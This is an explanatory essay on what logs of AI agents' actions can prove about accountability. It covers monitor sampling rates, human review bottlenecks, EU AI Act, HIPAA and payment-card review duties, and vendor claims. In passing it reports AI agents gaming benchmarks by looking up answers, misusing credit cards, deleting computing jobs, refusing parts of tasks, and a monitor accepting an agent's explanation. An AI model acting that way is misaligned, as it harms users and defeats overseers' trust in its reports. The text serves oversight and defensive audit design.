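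Kapoor and Stroebl also used a language model to help inspect the logs of their benchmark runs. The inspection revealed that some agents had searched for the benchmark on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, instead of solving the task. Other agents had misused credit cards in flight-booking tasks. Scores alone would not have shown either behavior. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) makes the general case for log analysis and cites tools for it, such as Docent and Inspect Scout.

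The surprises a model finds do not show how many it missed. To estimate that, people must read some of the runs that the model passed as clean. If they read 59 at random and find nothing wrong, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the runs the model passed are bad. At 5.8 hours a run, the check takes about 340 hours. At 33 minutes a run, it takes about 32, so it helps to measure the logs before deciding that the check would take too long.

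### Who opens the flags

Having a model read every log is far more affordable than having people do it. Kapoor and Stroebl's runs cost an average of $16 per million tokens. At that price, a model could read all 2.5 billion tokens once for another $40,000, while people paid $20 an hour would cost $2.5 million. (If the total counts repeated input, both figures shrink in proportion.) Still, having a model read everything would double the bill, which gives a company a reason to sample.

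A model can also read old logs that nobody has opened. From May 2025 to April 2026, the contractors who rate and test Claude's answers used it without the filters that block biological weapons content. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the setting that disabled the filters also stopped the system from recording which exchanges the filters would have flagged, so nothing reached a reviewer for eleven months.

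But the raw transcripts still existed. Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people had sent in that period, about 133 million exchanges, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them. All but 62 came from red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful answers, and Anthropic found no worrying misuse in those 62. At 15 minutes each, checking all 1,197 would take about 300 hours, and checking the 62 would take less than 16. An FBI auditor in 1999 could not have searched the logs that held Hanssen's searches this way without first working out what to look for. But Sonnet 5 also had a specific subject to look for, and no one knows how many transcripts it missed.

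After a model picks out which logs need attention, people still decide what to do about them, and they also make mistakes. Anthropic reviews the tasks it trains its models on, because a flawed task can teach a model to cheat. Programs flag suspicious tasks and a person decides on each. By spring 2026, flags were arriving faster than staff could handle them. Reviewers also wrongly dismissed some flags, so flawed tasks stayed in training longer than they should have. This example concerns training tasks rather than the logs of working agents, but reviewing those logs would have the same bottleneck.

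Human review can work at a small scale. In another Anthropic case, which Webull describes, Claude agents refused parts of a task and their operators did not notice until a manual review three days later. That is quicker than C2's weekly reading, although a refusal is easy to spot for anyone who checks whether the work is finished.

The 50 runs a week that reach Anthropic's researchers would take 288 hours to read in full, the work of seven people full time, if each is as long as Kapoor and Stroebl's higher estimate. Spending 15 minutes on each would take 12.5 hours, which one person could do in two days. At that pace, a reviewer would see about 4% of each run and depend on the monitor to pick the right 4%, much as Wetmore's administrators depended on their programs.

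There is much less evidence about organisations that only use agents. Nobody appears to have published a survey of how many agent logs these organisations open. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risks of agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but these are all large developers with specialist staff. Anthropic's economic researchers analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, which shows that it is possible to study agent logs in bulk. However, they were studying how people use the tool, and such a study would not usually lead anyone to investigate a particular run.

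In such companies the first reader is normally the employee who started the agent. Anthropic puts the average use of its coding agent at 20 hours a week. A person who spent all that time reading, at 250 words a minute, would get through 400,000 tokens, slightly less than one run at the budget limit in *Agent in a Bottle*. Most users presumably work during those hours and read far less.

A company can test its own arrangements by planting events, as with any other trail. Anthropic has published the transcript of Mythos 5's run, so the company can also pass that to its monitor, once with the reasoning and once without. The planted events should go through the same sampling as real traffic. If the monitor reads 0.2% of calls and a manager plants 30 events of one call each, there is a 94% chance that it reads none of them, however good it is at recognising trouble.

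## Stating what a log can prove about accountability

A company can truthfully tell customers that it logs every action its agents take, even if its monitor reads only 0.2% of their calls. Customers may take this as a promise that someone would notice if an agent did harm. But several other things must also happen before a record leads to anyone being held accountable for an action.

### From a record to an answer

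The chain has five links:

1. Recorded: the system wrote a record when the action took place.
2. Kept: the record still exists and nobody has altered it.
3. Retrievable: an investigator can find the record and make sense of it in time to use it.
4. Reviewed: a person or a program examined the record without first hearing of a problem from someone else.
5. Acted on: someone followed up what the review found and had the power to do something about it.

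Accountability can fail at any step from recording an event to acting on the record. When an Anthropic agent deleted computing jobs, nobody had logged the run, so there was no record to keep. The FBI recorded and kept Hanssen's searches and could retrieve them, but did not review them. When its computer specialists reported his password-breaking program, the bureau did not act.

Suppose a company records every tool call its agents make. A monitor reads 5% of the calls and recognises half of the harmful ones it reads, and staff look into 60% of its flags. The share of harmful calls that lead to an inquiry is

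1 × 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.5%

The log contains every harmful call, but 98.5% of them lead to no inquiry unless someone complains. If the calls were independent, a run with 100 harmful calls would have a 78% chance of causing at least one inquiry. The calls often aren't independent, because a monitor that accepts an agent's explanation once will probably accept it again, as Anthropic's monitor did with Mythos 5.

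"Every action" is also vague. A log of tool calls omits what a script does after an agent starts it, so a careful company would say it logs "every tool call".

### What four common claims need

| Claim | Recorded | Kept | Retrievable | Reviewed | Acted on | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "We can reconstruct what happened" | yes | yes | yes | no | no | a record of the starting conditions |
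| "We detect misuse" | yes | until the review | yes | yes, in time | yes, in time | a measured miss rate |
| "Our logging deters misuse" | yes | until the review | yes | yes | yes, at least sometimes | people who know that the review takes place |
| "This person is to blame" | yes | yes | yes | no | no | an identity in each record, and proof that the person could have known |

The chance of catching damage while it is happening depends on how often someone reviews the log. If an agent does its damage over ten hours, starting at a random time, a daily review has a 42% chance (10/24) of falling within those hours, and a weekly review has a 6% chance (10/168). Otherwise, the reviewer can only reconstruct what the agent did. An intruder who stays for months gives a daily reviewer many more chances, so a schedule that suits slow intrusions may be too slow for agents.

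Review deters people only if they know about it, as the National Computer Security Center recognised. A company that wants this effect has to tell its staff that it reads the logs, and staff have to see it follow up some cases. The evidence that this works is thin, and includes Hanssen's remark that monitoring would probably have stopped his searches. The claim also concerns the people who set agents their tasks, rather than the agents themselves. Mythos 5 treated the internet as a simulation, so it would have had little reason to expect a reviewer to object.

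Blaming a person requires the most evidence. An agent's harness would have to pass on the identity of the employee who started the run, including to any agents started by that agent, much as Solaris passes on its audit ID. If several employees' agents share one database password, the database log records only the shared account.

A logged identity does not show what the person could have known. An analyst who must handle 300 alerts in an eight-hour day has 96 seconds for each, far less than a serious alert needs. If the analyst closes the one alert that mattered, the log shows who closed it and when, but the workload is evidence against whoever set it. A fair judgement also needs a record of what the screen showed, how long the alert was open, how many others were waiting, and whether the analyst had the authority to stop the agent.

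### A duty to keep logs in the EU

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its main logging duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that control insulin doses or help employers decide on promotions. An agent that writes code for an office would usually fall outside this category.

*Article 12* on artificialintelligenceact.eu requires a high-risk system to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over its lifetime. This is close to the C2 clause that a system "shall be able to record". The logs must cover events that help identify risks, monitor the product after its sale, and monitor its operation. The article prescribes specific fields only for remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, for example by their faces). Those logs must contain the period of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the identity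 of the people who verified the result.

Articles 19 and 26 require the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it, to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, mainly data protection law, provides otherwise. Six months is at most 184 days, and Xu and colleagues cited an average of 188 days for discovering a sophisticated intrusion. A company that kept logs only for the minimum period would, in an average case, have deleted the records of the first days before it discovered the intrusion.

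None of the three articles requires anyone to read the logs at any interval. The European Commission's *Article 26* page requires deployers to assign oversight to competent people, monitor the system according to its instructions for use, and suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk. A deployer could do this by watching the system's output, without ever opening a log. Article 72 comes closer to a review duty, since it requires providers to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform. A provider could also make log review a duty for its customers by including it in the instructions for use, which Article 26 requires deployers to follow.

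These duties do not apply yet. In July 2026 the European Union adopted an amending act that postponed Articles 12, 19 and 26 from August 2026 without changing their wording. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists as high-risk, including promotion decisions, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already come under EU safety law, such as medical devices. A system on the market by the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

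### A duty to review logs in health care and card payments

HIPAA, the US health privacy law, has separate requirements for recording activity and for reviewing the records. The *January 2017 Cyber Newsletter* from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) describes the first as a duty to have mechanisms that "record and examine" activity in systems holding electronic health records. The second requires procedures to "regularly review" records such as audit logs and access reports. The *Information System Activity Review Overview* from MUHC, a health care organisation in the University of Missouri System, makes the same distinction for its staff between a system's capability to log and the process of reading the logs.

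The rule does not define "regularly", so each organisation has to. The University of Rhode Island (URI) policy requires the units it covers to define which staff review the records, which activity is significant, and how staff identify and report it. They must keep documentation of the reviews for at least six years. Where possible, nobody reviews their own account's activity. This addresses part of the problem C2 left open when it allowed a single administrator to hold all the privileges.

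The most detailed duty is in the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), which card companies impose on businesses by contract. A business must review these logs at least once a day:

- all security events
- logs of every system that stores, processes or transmits card data
- logs of all other critical systems
- logs of systems with a security function, such as firewalls and login servers

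It reviews other systems at an interval that it justifies in a risk analysis. It must also follow up on what the reviews find and keep the logs for 12 months, with the latest three months immediately available.

Since 31 March 2025 the business has had to use automated tools for the review. According to the council's guidance, reading logs by hand is difficult even for one or two systems. On a server as busy as the bank's HP-UX machine, people could not do it. "Reviewed daily" can therefore mean that a program ran every day and nobody looked at anything it did not flag.

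The standard also requires synchronised clocks, which matter for retrieval because an investigator may need to match an agent's tool call with the operating system's records of what the resulting script did. On a server that writes 1,667 records a second, a clock that is 30 seconds out shifts the match by about 50,000 records.

The PCI Security Standards Council's *AI Principles* cover agents, but the council describes them as guidance only. The ordinary requirements are binding, and they apply to an agent that can reach card data just as they apply to an employee.

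| | EU AI Act, high-risk systems | HIPAA, the two clauses above | Payment card standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording | the system must be able to log events automatically | mechanisms must record activity | logs must show who did what, when and where |
| Keeping | at least six months | no period | 12 months |
| Retrieval | access for authorities on request | no rule | latest three months immediately available |
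| Review | general monitoring, no interval for reading logs | "regularly" | daily for important systems |
| Action | report risks and suspend use | no rule | follow up anomalies |

### What an inspector can check

An EU authority will be able to check directly whether logs were recorded and kept. Under Article 21, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a provider must give an authority access to the logs under its control if the authority makes a reasoned request. Deployers have a general duty to cooperate. The limit to logs under the provider's control matters for agents, because the harness may belong to the customer, the model to a second company and the test machine to a third, in which case each has only part of the log.

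The amending act gives the European Commission's AI Office stronger powers over some systems. The office supervises most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, such as an agent that a laboratory builds on its own model and sells. It can enter premises, copy records, question staff, demand explanations and order a company to retain data. Such an order could stop a company from deleting logs after six months, but could not recover logs already deleted.

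Even with the whole log, an authority may be unable to tell whether anyone had read it. AESIA's *Records guide* (2025), non-binding advice from Spain's AI supervisor, partly addresses this by recommending that systems store who opened the records, with what permission, from where and when. An authority could compare those entries with the dates on which the log showed trouble. But the guide's example of how an employer might divide responsibility has nine roles, covering tasks such as design, storage, security, training and deletion, and none involves reading the logs for signs of harm.

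Under HIPAA, an inspector can ask for an organisation's review procedures and for proof that reviews took place. Without that proof, the organisation has a compliance problem even if nobody has misused its records. The department cited the lack of regular review in the Memorial Healthcare case. An EU authority with the same facts would have to argue that the deployer had failed to monitor the system's operation, which is harder to prove from an unopened log.

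The payment card standard also requires assessors to examine the written policy, observe the process and interview staff when they check the daily log review. For the periodic review of less important systems, they must also examine documented results. The standard therefore requires less documentary evidence for the more important logs. Staff who know that an assessor is coming can easily do the review that day.

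An assessor who wanted better evidence could ask for the notes from 59 random days in the past year. If all 59 had notes, the assessor could be 95% confident that the business had skipped fewer than 5% of days. The PCI Security Standards Council also suggests, but does not require, that the people who carry out the yearly staged break-in consider testing whether logging and detection work, which would amount to planting events.

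### Whether an unread log is worth keeping

Supporters of keeping unread logs treat them as evidence. AESIA describes an AI system's records as assets that can serve as evidence of events, and lists support in litigation among their benefits. The PCI Security Standards Council's *What is the intent of PCI DSS requirement 10?* (2014) states that without effective logging, a business cannot determine what happened in a breach, which data the intruder reached or for how long. It treats daily review as separately useful because it reduces the damage.

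The Hanssen case supports this view, because investigators relied on the log once they had a suspect. Logs can also become more useful with age, as when a newer model read through the old exchanges of Anthropic's contractors.

An unread log can also be evidence against its owner. If the log records a year of break-ins, a regulator or a victim can argue that the company had the means to notice them. A company that does not plan to read its logs therefore has a reason to delete them, though a legal minimum retention period, such as the EU's six months, limits how soon it can do so.

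Critics object to the assurance that a log appears to give. Rep. Casar's office and thezvi, for instance, objected to Anthropic's confidence that it would notice misbehaviour, but not to its keeping transcripts. Reading a log can also give false assurance if the reader takes an agent's explanation as proof of its intentions, as Anthropic first did.

The critics also worry that logging shifts blame to a nominal reviewer, who has the title but not the time or power to do the job. This could happen under the biometric rule in Article 12. The log will include the names of the people who verified a match and the input that produced it, so an investigator can judge whether the match was plausible. But the article does not require a record of how long they looked or how many matches they had to check that day, so their employer could name the two reviewers without disclosing their workload.

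Article 26 gives such a reviewer some protection, since it requires the deployer to provide overseers with competence, training, authority and "the necessary support". A reviewer with 96 seconds per case could argue that the employer had not done so, but would need rosters and case counts that the employer holds to prove it.

Supporters are right that logs help reconstruct events, and critics are right that reconstruction is not detection, so the two sides mainly disagree about how managers behave. If managers would otherwise pay for review, but drop it because "every action is logged" sounds sufficient, an unread log makes detection worse. If they would not have paid for review anyway, the log is an inexpensive gain. The evidence that managers drop review for this reason consists of individual cases, which do not show how often it happens. The evidence that logs help investigators is much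 stronger, so it makes sense to keep the log and correct the claim that logging is sufficient.

### Rewriting a vendor's claim

hoop.dev sells a gateway that controls the connections an AI agent opens to a company's databases and servers. In hoop.dev's *PCI DSS for AI coding agents*, the company states that its product "generates the access records an assessor reviews" for the payment card standard. These consist of authentication for each identity, limited grants of access and a protected audit trail. The page is more careful than most advertising. It tells customers that the product cannot make them compliant on its own, that it does not cover the model's prompts or output, and that an agent's own logs do not resist alteration.

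The phrase about the assessor could still mislead a hurried reader. An assessor visits to judge whether the business follows the standard, and may look at a sample of the log while doing so. The daily review is the business's own job. If the software works as described, the claim could read:

> hoop.dev records which identity connected to your systems through our gateway and what access it had, and protects those records from alteration. An assessor can use them as evidence for the requirements on recording and protecting logs. The records do not contain the agent's prompts or output, or any connection that bypasses the gateway. You are responsible for reviewing them every day and following up on anything suspicious.

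In this version, the claim is that the records exist and the product protects them. Keeping them for 12 months is left to the customer, since the original sentence has no retention period.

Another vendor's claim needs a larger correction. SafeClaw's *PCI DSS Requirements for AI Agents Accessing Cardholder Data* tells customers that verifying its "hash chain" satisfies the evidence for Requirement 10.3, on protecting logs. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a piece of data. In a chain, the program computes each record's hash from the record and the hash before it:

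hᵢ = H(recordᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

If someone changes record 500, its hash no longer matches, and neither do the hashes of the later records. Someone who controls the whole log can recompute all the hashes from 500 onwards, so the company also has to store the latest hash somewhere that person cannot reach.

Requirement 10.3 has four parts: limiting who can read the logs, preventing changes, copying the logs promptly to a secure server, and raising an alert when existing records change. A hash chain helps with the last part if a program checks the chain continuously and sends an alert when it finds a change. The chain does not limit who can read the log, and it does not copy records to another server. It would be accurate to claim that checking the chain can reveal whether anyone has altered a record since SafeClaw wrote it, but even an intact chain cannot show that SafeClaw recorded every action.

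A company that runs agents can make a stronger statement than either vendor, because it can test its own review. After planting 30 events, it might write:

> Our harness records every tool call our agents make through it, with the name of the employee who started the run. It does not record what a script does after an agent starts it. We keep the records for 12 months. A program reads all of them within an hour. Two analysts investigate its flags and have the authority to stop any agent. In our October test, they asked about 27 of 30 planted events.

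A customer can conclude from the last sentence, with 95% confidence, that the company misses fewer than 24% of events like the planted ones. The customer should still ask what kinds of event were planted and how many false alarms the analysts handled that month.
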